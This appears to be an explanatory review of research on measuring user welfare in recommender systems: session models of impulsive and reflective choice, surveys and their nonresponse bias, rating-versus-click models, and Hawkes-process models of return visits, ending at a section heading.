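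| 1 | 12.5% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 14.8% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 2.8 | −1.5 | 8.2 | 14.5 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 3.0 | −11.0 | 18.0 | 34.0 |

On the chips feed, the average number of wanted items never exceeds 3, however long the session, so in long sessions nearly every additional item is overrun. On the salad feed, the overrun levels off at an average of 2 items, so in long sessions nearly every additional item is one the user wanted. A ten-item session therefore leaves her about 1.5 worse off on the chips feed and about 14.5 better off on the salad feed.

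Theorem 5.1 covers the general case:

- If q is larger than p, utility rises with session length once sessions are long enough, and it rises at every length if v̄ is above 2W.
- If p is larger than q, utility falls with session length once sessions are long enough, and it falls at every length if v̄ is below 2W.
- If p and q are equal, utility rises with session length if v̄ is above 2W, and not otherwise.

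The threshold of 2W comes from the case where p and q are equal. Each additional item in a session then adds half a wanted item on average, which adds v̄/2 in value and subtracts W.

Surveys of short sessions can mislead a platform. On the chips feed, utility rises slightly between one item and three, and 43 percent of sessions last three items or fewer, so a platform that looked only at those sessions would see satisfaction rising on both feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if satisfaction rises at first and then falls, the platform could conclude that its content has high value but also high moreishness, and might help users limit their sessions.

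A falling curve shows that p is larger than q, which session lengths don't show. If the points on the survey scale are evenly spaced, a platform can also work out the ratio of v̄ to W from the curve. Kleinberg and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formula. The average score is then a constant plus a multiple of v̄ × N(t) − W × t, and because N(t) is not a straight line, the platform can tell how much of the score comes from wanted items and how much from time. This doesn't work when p and q are equal, because N(t) is then a straight line, like W × t.

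The theorem describes one kind of user on one feed. If the people who get more out of a platform also stay longer, reported satisfaction could rise with session length across users even though each person's longer sessions are worse for her. The platform therefore needs to compare sessions by the same person, or at least by similar people.

### Regretted time

A platform could also ask people how much time they want to spend on it and compare the answers with how much they do spend. In the session model, the difference is the average overrun, p/(1 − p), which depends only on moreishness. The user regrets 3 items per visit on the chips feed and 1 on the salad feed, so the platform could use this difference to tell the feeds apart without interpreting satisfaction scores.

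Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making regretted time a target. A platform could eliminate it by becoming so unattractive that nobody visited. Reducing it can also hurt people who do visit, if more tempting content is more valuable. In the example where v̄ = 3 + 2p, a user is best off when p is 0.5, even though she regrets one item per visit at that level and would regret none if p were 0.

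Regretted time also misses harm that involves no temptation. If a platform spreads one lesson over five videos, a user wants each video when she starts it, so she reports no regretted time. Low regretted time is therefore evidence of low moreishness, but not that users are well served.

### The people who don't answer

Few people answer online surveys. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) gives an average response rate of 0.75 percent. At that rate, 10,000 sessions on the chips feed would produce about 75 answers, only about six of them from sessions of more than ten items, where the two feeds differ most. A million sessions would produce about 630 such answers, which is probably enough to show whether satisfaction rises or falls, but far too few to score individual videos.

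Collecting ratings from more sessions would not help if the people who answer differ from those who don't. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used customer service chat logs to predict how customers who left no rating would have rated their sessions. Most of them were probably dissatisfied, though nobody observed their actual opinions, while the ratings that other customers did leave were much more positive. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), 64.85 percent of surveyed music listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Most rated songs they loved more often than songs they felt neutral about, and somewhat more often than songs they hated.

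Such a pattern could hide a loss. Suppose that in the ten-item sessions on the chips feed, every item the user wanted was worth exactly 3. She then gained if she wanted at least four items, which happens in about 28 percent of sessions. If users who gained were three times as likely to answer as users who lost, the average answer would correspond to a gain of 1.4, while the true average is a loss of 1.5.

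Engineers can partly correct for differences in who answers surveys. *USM* (2024), a paper on in-feed surveys about negative experiences, describes a separate model that estimates how likely each user is to submit a survey and uses the estimates to weight the answers. In the standard form of this correction, an answer from someone with a 1 percent chance of responding counts four times as much as one from someone with a 4 percent chance. This works if the differences in willingness to answer follow from things the platform knows about its users, so it can't correct for silence among unhappy users who look identical to happy ones in the platform's data.

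The timing of a survey also matters. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), some platforms ask users about their last session when they begin the next one. In the session model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so this is a good time to ask for its judgement. But the survey reaches only people who came back, and misses anyone who quit because of their last session.

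Other surveys ask about single items. Meta interrupts randomly chosen viewers of Facebook Reels to ask "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta lists sparse data and bias among the difficulties, and reports that the resulting model shows people more niche, high-quality videos and raises engagement, retention and satisfaction.

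A question like this could reveal clickbait, but it is poorly suited to detecting overrun. A viewer who meant to stop twenty minutes ago may truthfully answer that the video matches her interests very well. She also answers mid-feed, just after watching, when the impulsive self may still have some influence. Meta's survey model raised engagement, but not all survey models do. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that several platforms each had at least one item-level survey model that correlated with long-term retention, but not all such models did. The result depended on the survey's wording and on how the platform measured retention, and the researchers knew of no clear public evidence on the question.

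### When temptation affects the ratings too

Ratings are a more familiar form of feedback on single items, and people may give them with more thought than they give to a click. But a rating can still carry some of the item's pull. Anwar and colleagues allow for this by giving ratings a score of the same form as the choice score. A user's rating of an item depends on

λF × u + (1 − λF) × v,

where u is the item's enrichment, v is its temptation and λF is the weight of enrichment in her ratings. Write λC for the weight of enrichment in her choices. Anwar and colleagues assume that λF is larger than λC for every user, because rating something usually involves more reflection than picking it.

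Ratings can be more reflective than clicks and still favour the wrong item. Suppose the weight on enrichment is 0.25 in clicks (λC) and 0.75 in ratings (λF), with the remaining weight on temptation. Item A has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 10, while item B has an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 2. Item A scores higher on both clicks (8 against 2.5) and ratings (4 against 3.5), even though B is worth twice as much to the user. A platform that switched from clicks to ratings would therefore still recommend A.

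Combining the two scores solves the problem if the platform knows both weights. Writing r for the rating score and c for the choice score, a little algebra gives

u = [(1 − λC) × r − (1 − λF) × c] / (λF − λC),

which with these weights is (3r − c)/2. This gives 2 for item A and 4 for item B, as it should. The choice score enters with a minus sign, so of two items with the same rating, the one that people are more eager to click is the worse one. Its appeal explains more of its rating.

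A platform that gets the weights wrong can err in either direction. If it takes ratings at face value, which amounts to setting λF to 1, it ranks A first. If it sets λF too low, at 0.5, it attributes too much of the ratings to temptation. It would then estimate an enrichment of only 1.25 for an item with u = 5 and v = 10, compared with 5.5 for B, and would prefer B to an item that is both more tempting and better.

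### Whether the data fix the weights

Anwar and colleagues say that their framework "identifies" enrichment and temptation from behaviour and feedback, but they don't prove it. Their only theorem assumes the weights are known. For a platform that doesn't know the weights, they provide a procedure that searches for values that fit the data, but they don't prove that only one set of values fits.

Without further assumptions, many explanations fit a single user's scores. The table shows two explanations of the same scores for items A and B. In one, temptation accounts for a quarter of her ratings and three-quarters of her choices. In the other, her ratings reflect only enrichment and her choices reflect only temptation.

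| Item | Choice score | Rating score | Enrichment if λC = 0.25 and λF = 0.75 | Enrichment if λC = 0 and λF = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

Both explanations predict every click and rating equally well, and both make λF larger than λC, but they imply different answers about which item is better for her.

The full model has more structure, which may narrow the possibilities. Each user and each item gets a short list of numbers for enrichment and another for temptation, and multiplying a user's list by an item's matching list gives the item's enrichment or temptation for that user. An item's appeal also has a part that is the same for everyone. With many users and short lists, few combinations of weights might reproduce all the data. Whether only one does remains to be shown, and the answer would depend on whether enrichment and temptation really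 have this form.

The model is still ambiguous, because swapping enrichment and temptation for every item, and replacing each weight with 1 minus itself, leaves the predicted clicks and ratings unchanged. This resembles the swap of p and q in the session model. Only the assumption that λF is larger than λC, which treats ratings as the more reflective signal, determines which component is enrichment and which is temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that normative assumptions of this kind can't be learned from behaviour.

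### How the procedure fits the data

The platform starts with records of what it recommended in each round, what the user picked, and how she rated the items she consumed. Anwar and colleagues assume that the platform can convert a rating into the underlying score, and that it can tell when she chose something outside the platform but not what she chose.

The procedure starts with guesses for the users' and items' numbers and for each user's two weights, computes the clicks and ratings these would produce, and adjusts the guesses step by step to reduce a combined error. The rating part of the error is the squared difference between actual and predicted ratings. The click part penalizes cases where an option the user passed over has a higher predicted score than the one she picked, in proportion to the gap. The click formula as printed has the wrong sign, presumably by mistake, so minimizing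 it would favor these cases.

Anwar and colleagues assume that the outside options' enrichment and choice scores are unrelated. They also assume that the choice scores follow a normal distribution, whose average and spread the procedure estimates along with everything else, and that the platform knows the options' average enrichment, which it could learn from brief surveys about what people do off the platform. With these assumptions, the platform can calculate the probability that a user picks an item over whatever else she could be doing, and apply the greedy rule.

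The average enrichment matters most because it determines whether the platform tries to keep the user. If the estimate were too low, even a well-meaning platform would try to keep people who had something better to do. A survey could provide the estimate, but it would have the same low response rates and missing answers as a satisfaction survey.

### Simulated users and real ratings

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, 250 items and 100 outside options. They set the typical weight of enrichment at 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings, and made more enriching items slightly less tempting on average. In the first 25 rounds, each user saw 15 randomly chosen items per round, to give the algorithms data to learn from. In the next 50 rounds, an algorithm chose the 15 items, and the researchers added up the enrichment each user got on and off the platform.

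They compared their method with four baselines, which ranked items by enrichment alone, by temptation alone, by predicted ratings and by predicted choices. Their method gave users the most enrichment in every setting they report, whether the platform knew all the hidden values or had to estimate them. It still did so when they replaced the normal distributions of the items' shared enrichment and temptation with skewed ones that had more extreme values.

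The ranking of the baselines depended on the outside options. When these were less enriching and more tempting than the platform's items, recommending by clicks or by temptation alone beat recommending by ratings or by enrichment alone, because it kept users away from something worse. This is a reason not to simply replace clicks with ratings. But the simulated users follow the same behavioural model that the algorithm assumes, including a higher weight on enrichment in ratings. The simulations therefore show that the procedure can recover enough to be useful if the model is right, but they are not evidence that it is.

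A second test used 32 million ratings by about 201,000 users of MovieLens, a website where people rate films. The dataset doesn't record which films users were recommended or clicked on, so Anwar and colleagues simulated the clicks. They sampled users and films, took 25 of each user's ratings in chronological order, and treated each rating as a round in which the user chose that film. They treated the films a ratings-based recommender would have shown her at that point as the ones she passed over. If she had rated a film outside the sample, they counted it as an outside option.

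They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings (λF = 1), because MovieLens is primarily a site for giving opinions, not for watching films. They then estimated each film's temptation and each user's λC, and used these estimates as the true values in a new simulation of 50 rounds. Their method again beat ranking by ratings and ranking by clicks.

The test uses real ratings but has no direct evidence of temptation. The researchers estimated each film's temptation by treating a rating as a choice of that film over others that a hypothetical recommender would have offered at the time. The user may never have seen those offers, and she may have rated the film long after watching it. The researchers also set λF to 1, which removed the hardest part of the problem, separating enrichment from temptation when both affect ratings. The test shows that the method runs on data of realistic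 size and complexity, but a convincing test would need real choices from known menus and an independent measure of what people were glad to have watched.

### One trusted button

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, instead prove an identifiability result. They treat whether a user values a recommendation as a hidden yes-or-no fact. The designer picks one observable behaviour, the anchor, and assumes how it relates to value. For Twitter, Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users never press it on something they value.

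In this invented example, a designer uses presses of one button to estimate how likely a notification is to have value, given how users respond to it. Suppose half of all notifications have value, users never press the button on those, and they press it on 1 percent of notifications overall. They therefore press it on 2 percent of the notifications without value. If they press it on only 0.2 percent of the notifications they reply to, one in ten of those lacked value, so a reply implies a 90 percent chance of value. The designer can compare replies with clicks in this way instead of deciding herself how much each is worth. If she had assumed that 80 percent of notifications had value, the figure for replies would be 96 percent, but the behaviours would rank in the same order.

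The proof makes three assumptions about the anchor. The chance of pressing it must differ between items a user values and items she doesn't, whatever else she has done. Pressing it must not influence her other behaviour, which is plausible for a button that people press last. Once she has pressed it, her earlier behaviour, such as whether she opened the notification, must give no further information about whether she valued the item. Under these assumptions, the data determine the probability that a user valued an item for every combination of behaviours, provided the designer supplies the overall share of items that users value and the rates at which users open and click on items they value and items they don't.

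Those rates matter because people often open a notification to find out whether they want it, so opened notifications attract more presses of the button even if they are no worse. When the researchers ignored this, they estimated a 0.32 probability that a user valued a notification they had clicked, below the 0.5 assumed for the average notification. After they allowed for it, the estimates became more sensible: 0.65 for a click, 0.77 for watching a video, 0.84 for following a link and 0.93 for a reply. The data covered three days of millions of users' interactions with automated notifications.

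To estimate the rates, Milli, Belli and Hardt compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with notifications that its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that none of the random ones had value and half of the chosen ones did. If the algorithm had learned to choose notifications people couldn't resist rather than ones they valued, the method would count some of their pull as value. They call this step heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained on clicks may raise clicks for reasons other than value.

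It is unclear which self presses the button that serves as the anchor. The model estimates a 0.95 probability that a user values a tweet she lingers on for more than 12 seconds, slightly higher than for a tweet she replies to. If an infuriating tweet holds her attention and she scrolls on without pressing the button, the model counts her lingering as a sign of value. The estimate is right only if her reflective self would have bothered to press the button for a tweet she didn't value. The researchers reject the "favorite" button as an anchor for a similar reason, since people also use it to bookmark tweets or end conversations. They propose checking their estimates against surveys, but report only whether the estimates rank the behaviours in a plausible order.

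### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each participant, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Because the study randomised the order of the tweets and not which feed people used, it compares two selections of tweets for the same person and doesn't measure the effect of using either feed over time. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

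The table gives the main differences between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the chronological tweets' scores.

| Outcome | Algorithm compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
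| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of her political opponents | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. So for political tweets, the algorithm that raises engagement selects ones that people say they want less, which is what a welfare inversion would look like. Across all tweets, people preferred the algorithm's selection by 0.06 standard deviations. That is a small preference for an algorithm built to find what people like, but it isn't an inversion. The answers are also about single tweets, so they can't show whether people spent too long on the platform.

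The researchers then re-ranked each participant's roughly twenty tweets by the participant's own answers and kept the top ten. These contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's selection. They also contained less hostility, almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common. In contrast, the Facebook audit by Agan and her co-authors found that people's considered answers showed less racial favouritism than the feed did. Milli, Carroll and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly a reflective preference and not only a quick reaction. With so few tweets to choose from, about half of them picked by the algorithm, the re-ranking is weak evidence of what a platform could achieve with its whole stock. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national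 survey.

What people say they want can depend on how researchers ask. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts in a mock feed. They left out four people who showed no such gap, so the sample can't show how common the gap is, but it does show how people explain it. The participants blamed algorithms that put engagement ahead of quality.

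To reduce the temptation to give respectable answers, Kim and colleagues asked participants to design a news feed for an invented person instead of for themselves. Participants produced feeds of higher quality than an engagement-maximizing one, and found them more satisfying. They balanced accuracy and diversity against what would entertain that person, rather than simply picking the most reliable sources. The researchers see this as a reason to ask people about their broader values as well as about single posts. People can't rate everything they see, and an answer about one post may not apply to the next. Broader questions would need fewer answers, but a platform would then have to work out which posts satisfy a general wish for accuracy or variety.

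## What participation and return visits reveal

In the session model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, and a platform can observe that decision without a survey. Session lengths don't show this decision because they cover only people who opened the app.

If all users were alike, their visits would reveal little until they all quit at once. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore consider users with different outside options, some of whom leave while others stay.

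### Who still comes

In their example, outside options are uniform between 0.5 and 1, so the user with the best alternatives gives up twice as much per item as the user with the worst. Span is q = 0.5, and value rises with moreishness: v̄ = 1.7p + (1 − p). A user visits if her W is no higher than a threshold,

W* = v̄/(1 − q) ÷ E[T],

which is the total value of the items she wants divided by the number of items she sees. Kleinberg and colleagues plot the example as a graph. The figures in the table are computed from their model and do not come from any real platform.

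| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Share of users who visit | Items per user, counting absentees as 0 | Average utility of visitors | Average utility of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 100% | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 80% | 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 22% | 1.1 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75, visitors' sessions lengthen from 2 to 3 to 5 items, while the share of users who visit falls from 100 to 80 to 22 percent. Longer sessions combined with falling participation indicate that the content is more like chips than salad.

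A platform that tracked only its visitors' session length would raise p to about 0.81, where sessions reach 6.3 items and the last user is about to leave. If it instead counted the items consumed by all users, including those who don't visit, it would stop near p = 0.4. At that point 92 percent of users still visit, and average utility is 0.56, close to the maximum of 0.60.

People with the best alternatives leave first, which distorts any average over those who remain. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, visitors' average utility rises from 0.50 to 0.60, even though the average over all users falls. A satisfaction survey of visitors would therefore show an improvement.

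### From visits to utility

With a little algebra, the formulas give more than a warning sign. A user whose outside option equals W* gains nothing, so the items she wants must be worth W* × E[T] in total. For any other visitor,

E[S] = E[T] × (W* − W).

A platform that knew the distribution of outside options could infer W* from the share of users who visit, and then calculate utility without knowing p, q or v̄. The chips and salad feeds have identical session lengths, but the threshold is 1.2 for chips and 2.4 for salad. If outside options were spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5, 35 percent of users would visit the chips feed and 95 percent would visit the salad feed.

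This calculation assumes that users differ only in W, that they correctly predict what a visit is worth, and that some are near the threshold. Suppose v̄ stays at 3, q is 0.5 and outside options again range from 0.5 to 1. As p rises from 0 to 0.8, average utility falls from 4.5 to 1.5, but nobody leaves, because even the user with the best alternatives still breaks even at 0.8. Full participation therefore shows only that no user expects to be worse off for visiting.

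Platforms don't observe outside options, but experiments can show what people do instead of using a platform. In *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) offered randomly chosen users money to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram. Offline activities took up 39 percent of the time people cut from Facebook and 29 percent of the time they cut from Instagram. The researchers worked on Meta's behalf in an antitrust case that depended partly on what its products compete with.

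Goodman and colleagues also analysed a long-running experiment in which some users see no advertisements. Ordinary levels of advertising reduced use by only 2.0 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.62 minutes on Instagram. They infer that users gain far more from the platforms than they lose from the advertisements, with a net benefit of about $3.40 a day on Facebook. In the session model, the small reduction could also come from an impulsive self that ignores advertisements and keeps scrolling. An estimate based on users' choices would count those minutes as a benefit.

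Outside options also depend on what other people do. Goodman and colleagues cite a study by Bursztyn and co-authors in which people raised their valuations of alternative apps more when TikTok was to be banned for everyone than when they alone were to give it up. Someone may gain from visiting a platform because her friends are there, but be no worse off if it closed for all of them.

### Visits that lead to more visits

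Some visits are not reflective decisions. In *System-2 Recommenders* (FAccT 2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta give the example of picking up a phone to check for notifications. They also object that the session model makes visiting all or nothing, whereas people can visit more or less often. Their model therefore describes how often a user returns, which depends on both selves.

It is a temporal point process, which is a mathematical description of events that occur at random times. The central quantity is the intensity λ(t), the rate at which events are expected at time t, given everything that has happened so far. If the intensity is constant, the process is a Poisson process, and past events have no influence on future ones. In a Hawkes process, also called self-exciting, each event raises the intensity for a while, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. The standard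 form is

λ(t) = μ + Σ a·b·e^(−b(t − t′)),

where the sum runs over all earlier events, at times t′. The base rate μ covers events that no earlier event triggered, a is the average number of events that each one triggers directly, and b determines how quickly the effect fades.

For Agarwal and colleagues, the events are a user's visits, and each visit has two effects on later ones:

λ(t) = μ + Σ [a₁b₁e^(−b₁(t − t′)) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂(t − t′))].

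The part with subscript 1 belongs to the impulsive self and the part with subscript 2 to the reflective self. Agarwal and colleagues assume that b₁ is larger than b₂, so the impulsive effect fades faster. They reason that people get bored with content that only hooks them, while content that serves their goals gives them a lasting reason to return.

The strength of each effect depends on what the user saw. A vector, or list of numbers, describes each item, and x is the average of these vectors over a session. The user has a vector m for moreishness and a vector g for utility. The dot products m·x and g·x measure how well the session matches m and g, and a₁ and a₂ rise with them respectively. The simulations use a₁ = (m·x + 1)/4 and a₂ = (g·x + 1)/4, which keeps both between 0 and 0.5.

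Suppose, with invented strengths, that one user's sessions have a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and another's have a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4. Both users have a baseline rate μ of 0.3 visits a day and decay rates of b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1 per day. Each session directly triggers half a visit on average for either user, and both average 0.6 visits a day, so counting visits can't distinguish them. The timing of their visits can. Of the visits directly triggered by the first user's sessions, 77 percent come within twelve hours and 9 percent come after more than a day. For the second user, the figures are 49 percent and 30 percent.

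### What the theorem assumes

Agarwal and colleagues prove that visit times are enough to identify both vectors and both rates of fading. Their Theorem 1 requires the following conditions:

- The platform knows the items' vectors. Each of a₁ and a₂ is a known constant plus the product of the user's vector with a known transformation of x, and stays between 0 and 0.5.
- What a session contains may depend on when it happens, but not on when the user visited before.
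- Over time, the sessions' vectors span every direction in the space of item features, and there is at least one interval during which the user would see the same items whenever she arrived.
- Both rates of fading are positive, they differ from each other, and both user vectors have a length below 1.

The model also treats one user's visits as independent of everyone else's, which rules out the network effects that Goodman and colleagues discuss.

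The proof has two steps. While the items stay the same, a session's effect is the sum of two fading curves with fixed strengths. A classic result in statistics shows that such a sum can be split in only one way, which determines the rates b₁ and b₂. Once the platform knows these rates, it can recover m and g from their products with many different session vectors, as a regression recovers its coefficients.

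The second condition is hard to meet in practice. Recommenders learn from recent behaviour, and a user who returns after a week may see a feed of the best posts she missed. Agarwal and colleagues allow a session's content to vary randomly, as long as the variation doesn't depend on earlier visits.

The parameters are estimated by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed visits most probable. For a point process, the likelihood is the product of the intensities at the moments of the visits, multiplied by e^(−Λ), where Λ is the total intensity over the whole period. Parameter values therefore fit well if they give a high intensity when the user visited and a low intensity at other times. Theorem 2 states that the estimates approach the true values as the amount of data grows.

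The mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one, but only the assumption that b₁ is larger than b₂ makes the slow effect the reflective one, because swapping their labels would leave the probability of every sequence of visits unchanged. This assumption plays the same role as the assumption that ratings are more reflective than clicks.

"Utility" also has a narrower meaning here than in the session model, because it is not net of an outside option. Agarwal and colleagues note that a platform maximizing average utility over time might do better with an item that is good and moreish than with the most useful one. Suppose one kind of session has a₂ = 0.5 and a₁ = 0.1, and another has a₂ = 0.4 and a₁ = 0.5. With a base rate of 0.3, the user visits 0.75 times a day with the first kind and 3 times a day with the second. Daily utility, measured by a₂, is 0.375 for the first and 1.2 for the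 second. The calculation counts every extra visit as a gain because it leaves out what else she could do with that time.

### A million simulated sessions

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on data they generated from the model, with 1,000 items, vectors of ten numbers, μ = 0.3, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1. Each session contained between one and six randomly chosen items. They simulated one user at a time, since the method fits each user separately, and divided the visits into samples of 1,000 sessions.

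The errors in the estimates shrank as the number of samples grew. Another test kept b₂ at 1 and varied b₁ from 1 to 5. (The paper says b₂ varied, which must be a slip.) When the two rates were equal, the errors in m and g were very large because the two effects looked alike. The errors fell as the gap between the rates widened, and levelled off at about b₁ = 4. This test used 1,024 samples, or about a million sessions. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that many.

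A platform could pool similar users, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, but it would need to be sure that they were similar. If some visited often merely because they had more free time, a shared base rate would be too low for them, and the platform could mistake their extra visits for the effect of earlier sessions.

They then compared two ways of choosing a user's ten best items. The first used the estimated utility vector. The second represented engagement and used the sum of the estimated utility and moreishness vectors. Choosing by utility reached the maximum score of 0.5. Choosing by engagement did well when the two vectors pointed in similar directions, but its score dropped to almost half as soon as they pointed slightly apart.

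That drop is largely due to the set-up. The items cluster around ten perpendicular directions, so hardly any are good for both selves. Even a slight conflict makes the moreish cluster win, and its items have roughly no match with the user's utility, so they score (0 + 1)/4, or 0.25. In another simulation, engagement scored very low when few available items suited the reflective self, and its score rose as their share grew. These results show that the method works on users who behave as the model assumes.

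### Whether lasting pull reflects value

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep returning even when a platform doesn't serve their long-term goals. They leave out long-term addiction, in which someone's visits may have little to do with her experience. The session model also leaves out habit, though Allcott and colleagues found signs of it in social media use.

Habit would bias the estimate most if moreish sessions strengthened it more than other sessions did. Suppose each session builds a habit in proportion to its moreishness, with constant k, and the habit fades at the slow rate. The slow effect then depends on g·x + k(m·x), so this user's visits follow exactly the same pattern as those of someone with no habit whose utility vector is g + km. The estimator would return g + km for both users.

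Suppose item A matches the user's moreishness vector at 0.8 and her utility vector at 0.1, while item B matches them at 0 and 0.5. If k is 0.6, the estimator gives A a utility of 0.58 and B a utility of 0.5, so it ranks A higher even though A is worth a fifth as much to her. A habit that every session strengthened equally would do less damage, since it should raise the slow effect of all content alike and leave the ranking mostly intact.

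A lack of alternatives can also bring people back. If it is constant, it becomes part of the base rate and doesn't affect the estimates of utility. If it comes and goes, the estimator can wrongly count it as lasting pull. A user might visit twice a day when she is out of work and 0.3 times a day when she has a job, spend half her time in each state, and be unaffected by anything she sees. She would average 1.15 visits a day, but her rate just after a visit would average 1.78, because most of her visits fall in the periods without work. The method would attribute the difference to the content she saw in earlier sessions.

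Agarwal and colleagues propose letting the base rate vary over time. This would account for seasons and times of day, but not for changes in a user's life that the platform can't see. Choosing each session's content at random would help more, because what users saw would then be unrelated to how much free time they had. It would not remove the bias from habit, because in that case the content itself causes the later visits.

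Frequent use can also reduce later visits. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models visits without an impulsive self. In its model, users visit more often when recommendations are useful enough, but extended consumption reduces their interest. A decline in visits might then mean that a user needs a rest from content she values, and an estimator that omits this effect could attribute the decline to low utility.

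### Evidence from real platforms

Agarwal and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet tested their model in a real-world setting. The best evidence since then on its central assumption is indirect and comes mostly from experiments long enough to compare early and late effects. Sigerson and colleagues collect several of these experiments.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
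| Facebook sent only notifications it judged relevant | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking, including those against clickbait | After a month, activity was higher on most measures | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |
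| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | People put more effort into refining their searches | They came back less often |

These results fit the idea that things people don't value lose their pull over time. They don't establish that whatever lasts is valuable, which the estimator also requires. The workshop participants thought that published work exaggerates how often effects change sign over time, because reversals make more interesting reading. Early and late effects mostly agree, so either engagement usually tracks what people value, or habit and impulse last longer than the model allows. Usage measures can't distinguish between these explanations.

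Pinterest's experiment with badges, the markers that prompt people to open an app, shows how hard it is to interpret a lasting effect. Badges raised the number of daily users by 7 percent soon after launch, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 percent. The remaining gain may come from people whom badges remind of something they want, or from people who can't leave a badge unopened. The badges also stayed in place, so the experiment doesn't isolate the lasting effect of any one visit.

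Evidence on ranking can also be read in two ways. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* defines retention as the active choice to use a platform. Several platforms have kept some users on a mainly chronological feed for months or years, and those users came back less than people whose feeds ranked posts by predicted engagement. If returning reflects utility, engagement ranking is serving people well. Surveys might settle the question, but few ranking changes affect satisfaction enough for a platform to detect. Facebook's internal documents describe survey measures of satisfaction as often too noisy to guide everyday product decisions.

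Researchers who have compared return visits with what people express have found a weak link. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) scored the sentiment of the prompts that developers typed into a software tool and found a correlation of 0.15 with whether they came back. Sentiment therefore accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in returning. Developers may have to use a tool for their work, whatever they think of it.

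How quickly people return is also an unclear signal. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that people come back sooner after longer sessions. The median return time was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions over five minutes than after shorter ones, and about 2.7 hours shorter when the cut-off was twenty minutes. The paper treats quick returns as a step towards retention, but in the model of Agarwal and colleagues a burst of quick returns indicates a moreish session. The comparison is observational, and heavy users probably have both longer sessions and shorter gaps between them.

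What people return for may be more informative than how soon they return. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) studies Pinterest users who go back to something they saved, such as a ramen recipe. Of the users who saved an item, 19.5 percent saw it again the next day and 8.7 percent on the ninth day. The paper says such returns arguably indicate satisfaction, but it takes this link for granted. Saving a recipe and cooking from it days later looks more like a reflective plan than opening an app out of boredom does.

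A direct test of the two-effect model would take a long time. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effect of a ranking change on a social media platform's daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. Short experiments also oversample very active people and miss anyone who doesn't visit while they run, even though those absences would be evidence for the test.

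Return visits can also become less informative once a platform tries to increase them. Agarwal and colleagues note that a platform could gain daily users by serving content so moreish that its impulsive effect alone kept bringing people back. One participant at the workshop gave a simpler example. If activity on the seventh day has predicted long-run use in past experiments, a team can raise it by sending everyone a notification every seven days.

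## Breaks, autoplay and experiments that return control to the user

A platform can learn about the two selves within a single session, without waiting for return visits, by changing the interface and observing how users respond. If the feed pauses and asks the user whether she wants to continue, her reflective self makes a decision that her impulsive self would often have made. Kleinberg and colleagues propose using such changes to find out what kind of content a platform has. A user who still wants more will tap through the break, while one who stayed only because of her impulsive self will leave.

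### What a break reveals

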